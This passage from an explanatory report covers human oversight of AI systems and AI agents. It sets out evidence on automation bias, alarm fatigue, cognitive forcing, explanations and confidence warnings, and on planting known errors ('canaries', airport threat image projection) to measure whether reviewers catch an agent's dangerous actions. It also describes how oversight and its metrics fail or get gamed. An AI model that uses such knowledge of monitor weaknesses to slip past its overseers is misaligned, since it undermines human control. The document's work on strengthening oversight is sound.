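Outside medicine, too, a person and an AI system together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination outperformed people alone but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while those that involved creating something showed more promise.

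Combining people with AI tended to give better results than either alone when the people were more accurate, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make its results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so cases where a person makes the results worse are probably more common now. For example, in Goh's trial, which is included in Sánchez's later review of medical studies, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it.

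A fairly good overseer can increase the number of errors. Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The overseer corrects 30 of them but also changes 38 of the 950 correct decisions (4%) to wrong ones. There are now 58 errors instead of 50.

The overseer can still improve safety. If the overseer can only pause a decision and refer it to someone else, the same judgements leave 20 wrong decisions instead of 50, along with 38 needless referrals. Most of the experiments measured average performance, which counts every error the same. Where a wrong action does far more harm than a delay, an overseer who is less accurate than the machine can still be worth having, as long as the overseer's mistakes only lead to a pause.

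### Does a second checker make the first one careless?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. People who know that others are on duty may try less hard, and an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks. Critics of double-checking in hospitals have objected that it spreads responsibility between nurses.

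Swain and Guttmann considered a version of this objection and rejected it. They pointed out that a check does more harm than good only if the worker makes more extra errors than the checker catches, and they knew of no such case in the work they studied. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the worker would have to make ten times as many before the check became harmful.

Their reply is much weaker if the checker catches only half of the errors, because the worker would then need to make only twice as many to cancel the benefit. That is possible, since errors more than doubled when people watched in groups in the experiment Skitka cites.

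Slackness does the most damage when the checkers' misses are also dependent. Suppose that a checker working alone misses 10% of failures, and that adding a colleague makes each of them miss 20%. If their misses are independent, only 4% of failures get past both, which is still a clear improvement. But if dependence is so high that the colleague misses 60% of what the first checker missed, 12% of failures get through, which is worse than with one checker working alone.

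### Do error counts ignore the accidents that people prevent?

Resilience engineers, who study how organisations cope with the unexpected, object to counting human errors. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite argue that work usually goes well because people keep adjusting to conditions that designers did not foresee. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, an analyst who studies only that failure learns little about how people made the other 9,999 succeed.

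The Halden study provides some support for this. The seven crews that started emergency cooling late had failed by one measure, but all of them recovered, and most of the analysts had underestimated the likelihood of that. THERP does allow for recovery, but Bell and Swain explain that analysts mostly consider whether operators follow their instructions correctly and only occasionally consider actions outside them. The method can therefore overlook both helpful and harmful improvisation, so leaving improvisation out does not always make people look worse than they are.

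The objection is strongest when an organisation wants to replace a person with an automatic check. Suppose an AI agent takes 100 dangerous actions of known kinds and 20 of kinds that nobody foresaw. An automatic check misses 5 of the 100 and all of the 20, or 25 in total. A human overseer misses 10 of the 100 and 10 of the 20, or 20 in total. A test that included only known kinds would favour the automatic check, although the overseer misses fewer dangerous actions overall. If the two fail independently and either can stop an action, only about 10 or 11 actions get past both, nearly all of them of kinds that nobody foresaw.

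## Which changes to alarms, screens and working routines help?

A person may catch failures that the designers of an automatic check did not foresee, so organisations have good reason to help that person catch more. An alarm spares people from watching a quiet screen for hours. But when failures are rare, even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms, so people tend to stop responding.

### Why most alarms are false

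Suppose that a detector scans the 100,000 actions an AI agent takes in a day, and that 1 in 1,000 of them is dangerous. The detector flags 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are true. In general, the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

where $p$ is the base rate, $H$ is the share of dangerous actions flagged and $F$ is the share of harmless actions flagged. Harmless actions are so much more common that a small change in $F$ matters far more than a small change in $H$.

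| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Flags every dangerous action | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Flags only 0.1% of harmless actions | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Sounds only if a second, equally good detector agrees | 98 | 10 | 91% |

The last arrangement misses one additional dangerous action, but it leaves the overseer with 108 alarms to investigate instead of 1,098. The gain would be smaller if the detectors made some of the same errors, as two that read the same log probably would.

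Flagging as much as possible and letting a person sort out the false alarms works only while that person keeps investigating. If the overseer comes to ignore half of the original detector's alarms, about 50 of the 100 dangerous actions get through. A detector that flagged only 80 of those actions would let 20 through, provided the overseer found its alarms credible enough to investigate them all.

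### Alarm fatigue in hospitals and control rooms

Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, over 80% of which need no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Staff who hear too many such alarms respond late or not at all, which researchers call alarm fatigue. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described silencing an alarm without checking it if the same alarm had been sounding for days. Another recalled a patient whose blood pressure fell suddenly while a colleague's back was turned. Staff noticed late because someone had silenced the alarm. They resuscitated the patient, who did not recover as well as they had hoped.

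*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of the alarms from patient monitors were false. American authorities have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue, and in 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made safer alarms a national goal. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, though some may not have involved fatigue. Interviews and death counts show that the problem is serious, but not how many emergencies staff will miss at a given rate of false alarms.

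Operators in process plants can also get more alarms than anyone could handle, whether or not the alarms are true. In July 1994, lightning upset the process at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and for several hours an alarm sounded every two or three seconds. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that several operators did not notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled and caused an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms.

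In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the British safety regulator HSE recommends the report on that accident and EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems. Process Engineering's *Alarms should not undermine safety and productivity* gives the limits that the guide sets.

| Alarms per 10 minutes | EEMUA 191's assessment |
|---|---|
| Average below 1 | Very likely acceptable |
| Average below 2 | Manageable |
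| Average above 5 | Likely to demand too much |
| Average above 10 | Very likely unacceptable |
| Peak below 10 | Should be manageable |
| Peak of 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| Peak above 100 | Definitely excessive |

The two Milford Haven operators had 250 alarms per 10 minutes, which is excessive even if they shared them equally and had 125 each. An intensive-care patient's 820 alarms a day come to almost 6 per 10 minutes, so a nurse with two such patients would exceed the guide's highest average. The detector in the earlier example would raise about 8 per 10 minutes, day and night, but adding the second detector would reduce this to fewer than 1.

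Having few alarms is not enough to make people respond to them. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms that sounded 300 to 400 times a day, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. That is two or three per 10 minutes, close to the level that EEMUA 191 calls manageable. Operators presumably have to learn from experience that the alarms are worth answering.

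Alarm priorities help only if engineers use the high ones sparingly. In a thesis, Hills compared companies' alarm records with EEMUA 191 and two formal standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. High-priority alarms were five to six times as common as the standard limit. An operator who sees that many urgent alarms still has to guess which to answer first.

Some repairs are simple. According to Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm*, a small number of alarm points cause half of all alarms, often because an instrument is faulty or the alarm limit is too close to normal operation. *Principles for alarm systems design* describes ways to deal with the rest. Designers can filter out an alarm, so that it never reaches the operator, or suppress it, so that it disappears from the main display but remains available at a more detailed level. As a last resort, operators can "shelve"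 a nuisance alarm for a while. All three methods can hide a true alarm, but an operator can still look up one that is suppressed or shelved.

Hospitals can adjust alarm settings to each patient. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which training nurses to do this reduced both false alarms and alarm fatigue. Other research found that nurses often keep the default settings. Less fatigue should help nurses notice emergencies, but it doesn't prove that they notice more of them.

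### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

After an alarm directs overseers to a case, they still have to judge it, and if they see the machine's answer first, they may simply adopt it. Cognitive forcing requires people to think about a case before they can accept the machine's answer, usually by making them commit to their own answer first. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have a similar purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

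Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online volunteers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 75% of the time. In some rounds the volunteers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing rounds they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to ask for it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

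| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing restored just under half of the correct answers lost because of the AI's mistakes, but it barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three-quarters from about 72% to 67%. It seems to have made people warier of good advice as well as bad, which is worthwhile only where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

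The benefit of judging first can also disappear once people see the machine's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in two cases and the wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% ended with the right answer. This was not statistically significantly different from the 34% among people who confirmed or changed the assessment without judging first.

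### The heart-sound trial

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on a system that was gradually failing. The 48 participants in the trial, whom the paper describes as physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents still working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors.

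Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, as normal or abnormal. The experimenters told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10. In the last block, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

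Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three they did better than the AI, so they overrode some of its mistakes, but worse than people judging unaided. The unaided figure comes from the first answers of the group that had to judge before getting the AI's help. Those answers did not get significantly less accurate across blocks, so harder recordings do not explain the fall in accuracy.

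Cognitive forcing, which here meant having people judge before they saw the AI's answer, did not prevent them from agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who judged first ended with 52% of their answers correct, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI first. There were only two possible answers, so those who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI the other 48% of the time. With 24 people in each group, the trial is too small to conclude that forcing does harm, but it gives no sign that forcing helped.

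Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the experimenters asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that judged first, participants became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers did not become less accurate. This mistake would be understandable, because someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate has good reason to think the system is right.

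The trial has limits. Reliability fell in the same order for every participant, and the last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which produced the result. Participants also had no patient to examine, but in practice failures may be subtler and clinicians busier, either of which would make a failing system harder to notice.

Other evidence also suggests forcing is unreliable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The methods worked least well for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

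Still, a person's first judgement can be useful even if they later abandon it. In both the courtroom experiment and the heart-sound trial, people's first answers were better than their final ones when the AI was wrong. An organisation could therefore record the first answer and, if it differs from the AI's, send the case to another person.

It could also count the disagreements. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of the time, and the physician and the AI err independently. If the AI is 96% accurate, they will disagree on about 2 recordings in 10. If its accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree on about 4 in 10, and if it falls to zero, on 8 in 10. The count could therefore show that something had changed, even if the physician assumed each disagreement was their own mistake. The heart-sound trial did not test either idea.

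### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Designers often add an explanation so that people can see how a machine reached its answer. The explanation may reveal a mistake, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation by giving 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with written descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each. The researchers kept the model's own mistakes instead of planting errors, which makes the test more realistic than most.

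| What the radiologists saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges separate cases with sound explanations from cases with faulty ones. For the list, the figures show how often radiologists gave the top diagnosis.

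Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They got 12 percentage points more cases right than those without AI and 7 points more than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but there is little sign of this, since they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more readily. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%, but the advantage for radiologists who saw the reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

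The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Radiologists who saw it followed wrong advice at least twice as often, even though alternatives might be expected to encourage doubt. The researchers suggest that a list can look complete, so readers stop thinking of other diagnoses.

Explanations may help more when they make an answer quick to check. In five experiments with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. This fits the earlier calculation in which a programmer stopped checking because each check took too much time. If an AI agent asks to delete 40 files, a list of when somebody last opened each file helps the overseer check the request more than a paragraph about why the deletion is safe, which adds more text to take on trust.

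### A warning light for each answer

A general notice that AI can make mistakes does not help anyone find them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge changes how people see their options but leaves them free to choose. The team had earlier found that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse when given faulty advice.

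In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Physicians in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a coloured light beside each recommendation. Three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial registration, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

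In a randomised trial, the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is promising, but the score combines the quality of the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so it does not measure the share of errors that physicians caught. The trial also cannot show whether the lights or the accuracy figure made the difference.

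The lights act as a second checker, but not a fully independent one, because GPT-5.1 wrote the advice and was also one of the three models that rated it. A wrong answer with a green light could be worse than one with no light, because the green light would give the physician a reason to be less careful.

Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which also made a red light unusually informative. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, about 89% of red lights are correct warnings. If only 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, only about 7% of red lights are correct, and physicians might learn to ignore them as nurses ignore alarms.

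### Designing the overseer's job

A good screen does little for an overseer who is exhausted or afraid to stop the work. In the laboratory, even very short breaks reduced the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in people's ability to detect signals the longer they monitor, although the signals were much simpler than an AI agent's log.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue, and that developers make AI agents pause at important points. They drew these ideas from earlier research and did not test them on people overseeing agents. After each rotation, the new overseer has to find out what the system is doing. If that takes 10 minutes and overseers rotate every 30, the person in charge is poorly informed a third of the time. The previous overseer can stay for those 10 minutes, but the organisation then has to pay both people.

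Overseers also need authority to stop the work without being punished for false alarms. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, an overseer who treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a needless stop catches 84% of dangerous actions. If managers complain about every needless stop until the overseer treats a miss as only 10 times as bad, the same person catches 44%. A written right to stop the work therefore helps little unless managers accept the needless stops that come with it.

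AI advice may make people less willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to give a judgement 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Putting money at stake raised the rate with advice to only 7%. Across the experiments, financial stakes made people more likely to override the AI, and their accuracy improved. Overseers who can refer difficult cases to someone else may therefore seldom do so once they have seen a confident answer from the AI.

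Bainbridge recommended regular practice without automation. This might keep an overseer's skills from fading, but the Polish colonoscopy study did not test it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making physicians judge first might help maintain their skills, even though it did not improve their decisions and would take more time.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops to ask overseers what would make their work better. Four groups of psychologists and computer scientists first checked an AI system's grading of student tests, with 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on places where they understood the AI to be weak. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into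 how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. The researchers combined these wishes with a theory of job design to produce 12 recommendations for oversight screens.

In a follow-up, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried some of these ideas in a real job. They spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, so they had no common standard for what counted as a mistake.

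After two months, the researchers let the tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another and send messages to students. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments. Tutors liked choosing what to review, and sharing odd conversations gave them a sense of community. But they were still unsure whether their work made a difference, and the researchers concluded that a better screen cannot solve this if overseers never see the results of their interventions.

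The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The filter could improve their experience but lead them to catch fewer mistakes, because they used it to find the most stimulating conversations, which are not necessarily the ones with the worst mistakes. If everyone filters out short conversations, for example, nobody will notice an error that occurs only in those. Assigning some conversations at random would avoid this, but would make the work a little more boring.

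### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how directly researchers have tested whether they help people catch errors. Nearly all the tests used errors or signals that the experimenters had planted.

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short breaks | Laboratory experiments on detection | Much smaller decline over time, but only for simple signals |
| Explanations that make checking quick | Five experiments on reliance on wrong answers | Less reliance when checking was easier than doing the task |
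| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with volunteers and a trial with physicians and medical students | Helped with meals, but not with heart sounds or psychiatric risk |
| Confidence light for each answer | One randomised trial with physicians | Better reasoning scores, with no separate figure for errors caught |
| Fewer false alarms | Calculation, accident reports and a study of nurses' training | Less alarm fatigue, with an unknown effect on missed emergencies |
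| More varied and sociable review work | Three months with eight tutors | Some parts of the work improved, with no measure of errors caught |
| Rotation, fatigue training, protected authority to stop, and manual practice | Proposals based on related research | Unknown for people who oversee AI |

An organisation need not adopt these changes in this order. Cutting false alarms is a sensible place to start because it saves the overseer work, even if it doesn't improve attention. Judging first adds work to every case, so an organisation should check that the practice catches more errors in its own setting before making it routine.

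## How can an organisation find out whether its overseers catch errors?

An organisation that introduces a new screen or working routine needs to know whether its overseers then catch more errors. It cannot learn this from its ordinary records, because they omit the errors that nobody noticed. It can instead plant known errors in the work and count how many its overseers find. Many airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

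### Why approval records are not enough

Suppose that two companies each have a reviewer who checks 10,000 of an AI agent's actions and blocks nine of them, all dangerous.

| | Dangerous actions | Blocked | Missed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 10 | 9 | 1 | 99.91% |
| Second company | 90 | 9 | 81 | 99.91% |

The second reviewer misses nine in ten dangerous actions, but the two companies' records are identical until a missed action causes visible harm. A manager could easily take the high approval rate as a sign that the agent is good. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies often evaluate agents by how rarely users disapprove of the agents' actions, so a tired reviewer who approves everything makes the agent look better.

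A second person could re-examine a sample of the approved actions, but the sample may not include any misses if they are rare. At the first company, only 1 of the 9,991 approved actions is a miss, so an audit of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including it, and the auditor might overlook it too. If the organisation plants errors instead, it knows where they are and decides how many there are.

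### False threats on airport X-ray screens

Airports plant false threats with a system called threat image projection (TIP), which many countries require. The software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, matching the threat's colour and brightness to the objects it overlaps. When the screener flags the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has tens of thousands of these images, according to its web page *Covert Testing*.

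At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before returning to work. TSA sets a secret monthly target and retrains screeners who fall below it.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined threat image projection at a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the false threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the threat was in an odd position, such as partly inside the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would put it there, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images to be unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

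Riz à Porta and colleagues think the TIP hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would detect, because unrealistic threats should generally be easier to spot. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those with higher rates also do better in a certification test. However, it counts only hits, so an airport needs to count false alarms as well.

The organisation also has to collect the results. Nearly 14% of US airports submitted no TIP results in the 2013 financial year, according to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to the US Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. TSA had also switched the system off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible.

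### Covert tests with real objects

TSA also sends people through checkpoints with knives, guns and simulated bombs. These covert tests cover more of the screening process than a TIP test, which ends when the screener flags the image. In a covert test, somebody also has to search the bag or the passenger and find the object.

Covert tests work only if they stay secret, because a screener who knows that a test is coming can be unusually careful until it is over. In the 2015 financial year, a contractor repeated TSA's tests at 40 airports, and Grover reports that screeners did worse than when local TSA staff ran them. TSA already suspected that some local tests were not secret, because some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. The contractor's first results seemed to confirm that suspicion. A later version of *Covert Testing* explains that when officers begin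 to recognise the testers' methods, the testers devise harder ones.

Covert tests can give much worse results than TIP. The 95% miss rate that Peltier and Becker cite apparently comes from undercover government tests, whereas screeners at the European airport missed 12% of TIP's false threats. The two figures come from tests in different countries, with different objects and procedures, so the gap between them does not measure how much TIP overstates detection. Covert tests by the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general also raised concerns about body scanners and their software, so screeners were not responsible for every failure. But the inspector general's tests in 2017 again found deficiencies in screeners' performance, according to GAO.

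### Do planted items also improve detection?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting extra ones might help them find the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this with simulated luggage X-rays. Volunteers searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during those bursts. The share of targets that volunteers missed was then no higher for rare targets than for frequent ones.

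They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly made them more willing to report a target. Two later studies, one with airport screeners and one with specialists who read cervical smears, found that bursts improved sensitivity too. The effect wears off within a few dozen images, so an organisation would have to keep repeating the bursts.

Caruso and colleagues explain that feedback given only during the bursts leads people to expect more targets, unlike feedback on every case.

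Airports scatter their false threats through the work instead of grouping them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this approach on students who looked for a letter T among similar shapes. The students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and received no feedback. In one condition, the experimenters mixed in 50 "probe trials", extra displays that always contained a T and were followed by feedback, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. The students found more of the original targets with the probes than without them, and a single burst of 50 extra displays helped about as much.

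Three further experiments used two targets, T and O, to find out when and why probes help.

| Participants | What the experimenters tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | How often each letter appeared in the probes | Larger gains for letters that appeared more often, and no gain for a letter that never appeared |
| 32 | Eye movements, with one letter in 80% of the probes | Hits rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and people looked first at shapes like the more common letter |
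| 81 | Probes with and without feedback | Hits rose from 68.7% to 74.4% across both groups, with no significant difference in the size of the gain |

In the eye-tracking experiment, students looked earlier at shapes that resembled the usual probe, but they did not inspect more of the display before deciding that no target was present. This explains why probes do little for other targets. False alarms stayed rare in all four experiments, so the students seem to have become better at finding the letters, not just more willing to report them. However, a T is much easier to recognise than most faults in a program.

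Chen and Howe compared planted items with a second reader on a harder task. In the double-screening condition, two people searched every image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other condition, one person searched each image, which left time for extra images that always contained a target. These "catch trials" raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the extra targets, since a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

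Catch trials probably led people to find more targets than double screening did. But when the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against trying catch trials in hospitals. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, who were students and other volunteers, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. But it suggests that planted items are a poor replacement for a second reader when real errors are hard to recognise.

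If planted errors make people more alert, the score reflects how they perform while the planting continues, and they may do worse after it stops. Planting very many errors can also make the score too high. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, students' average score (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) was 0.56 when half of the displays contained a target but 0.40 when a tenth did. The two scores correlated at 0.67, so a quick test with frequent targets can help identify the better searchers, but it overstates how well they will find rare targets.

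### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose that a reviewer misses each planted error with probability $m$, independently of the others. The chance of catching all $n$ of them is $(1-m)^n$. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the approximation $3/n$ comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A reviewer who catches all of 10 planted errors could still have a miss rate as high as about 26% (the approximation gives 30% because it is rough for small $n$). If the reviewer catches all of 30, the upper limit falls to just under 10%. Each miss raises the number of planted errors needed to establish the same limit.

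| To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below | Errors needed if the reviewer misses none | If the reviewer misses one | If the reviewer misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

An organisation has to decide in advance how many errors to plant. If it keeps adding errors until the reviewer reaches a passing score, the 95% figure no longer holds.

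Testing a reviewer with 30 planted errors is manageable. If the reviewer checks 200 actions a day and 1 in 100 is a planted error, the test takes 15 working days. With natural errors, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the reviewer would need 150 working days to check the roughly 30,000 actions that would include 30 dangerous ones, and somebody else would have to identify those 30 reliably.

Small tests are less suitable for judging individuals. A screener who detects 88% of false threats in the long run and sees 30 a month will, by chance, score below 80% about one month in 16. An airport that retrained everyone with such a score would regularly retrain people whose work had not changed.

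### Errors unlike the planted ones

The calculation applies only to errors of the same kinds and difficulty as the planted ones. Suppose that 80% of an agent's dangerous actions delete the wrong files and 20% give the wrong people access to data. A reviewer misses 5% of the wrong deletions and 70% of the access errors, or 18% of dangerous actions overall. If the company plants only wrong deletions, it will estimate a miss rate close to 5%. Planting more of them would make that estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 18%.

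The company could instead plant several kinds of error, drawn from past incidents, and report a result for each. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 10% of each of ten kinds would take about 300 planted errors. They should be as hard to notice as real ones, or the test will overstate how well reviewers do, as it would if an airport tested its screeners with a gun on top of a purse. Even then, the test won't show whether reviewers would catch kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

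Catching an error does not help if the reviewer cannot stop the action in time, so the organisation should sometimes test the whole response, as covert tests do at airports.

### Planted errors and warning signs for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in the output of AI agents. If overseers miss one, the organisation can give them a break, a different task or retraining. The system must block a planted command even when the overseer approves it. One experiment with 1,053 testers used swapped commands to see what people would approve.

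They also suggest watching for changes in how people review. Each of these changes can have an innocent explanation.

| What to record | Possible sign of careless review | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Falls while the approval rate stays the same, or does not rise for more complex work | Practice has made the reviewer faster |
| Override rate | Falls over time or as the work becomes more complex | The agent has improved |
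| Requests for evidence | Do not increase when more is at stake | The screen already shows enough |

Such records are easy to collect, and a sudden change is a good reason to plant more errors and find out what has happened. An extreme value can be informative without further testing. For example, someone who approves a 300-line code change after four seconds has not read it. But a ten-minute review is only weak evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have spent most of that time on something else.

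Mitchell and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposals. One is that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. The other is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people have a reason to improve it. Reviewers who know their employer tracks review time can leave the window open before they click "approve", and they can request evidence they never read. Planted errors are harder to game, but reviewers can warn one another about them or block almost everything. Changing the planted errors often would make warnings less useful, and counting needless blocks would expose reviewers who block almost everything.

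Pooling the results would reduce the surveillance, because the company would not need to record who had received which error. If ten reviewers each received three planted errors and caught all 30, the company could conclude that the team's average miss rate was probably below 10%. Pooling also fits TSA's stated aim for its covert tests, which is to find weaknesses in training, procedures and technology rather than to catch individual officers. But a good average can hide one very poor reviewer, since someone who misses half of all errors still has a 1 in 8 chance of catching all three.

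To offer reviewers a break or retraining after a miss, the company needs individual results. It should not conclude much from a single miss, because even a reviewer who misses only 5% of errors has a 79% chance of missing at least one of 30 errors. The company may reasonably offer a break after one miss, but that miss is a poor reason to lower the reviewer's performance rating.

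## How can a system stay safe when the overseer misses something?

Even a reviewer who catches every planted error will probably miss some real ones. Error-tolerant design keeps a single mistake by a person or a machine from causing serious harm. For example, a kettle that switches itself off when it boils dry is safe even if its owner forgets it.

### From removing the hazard to relying on attention

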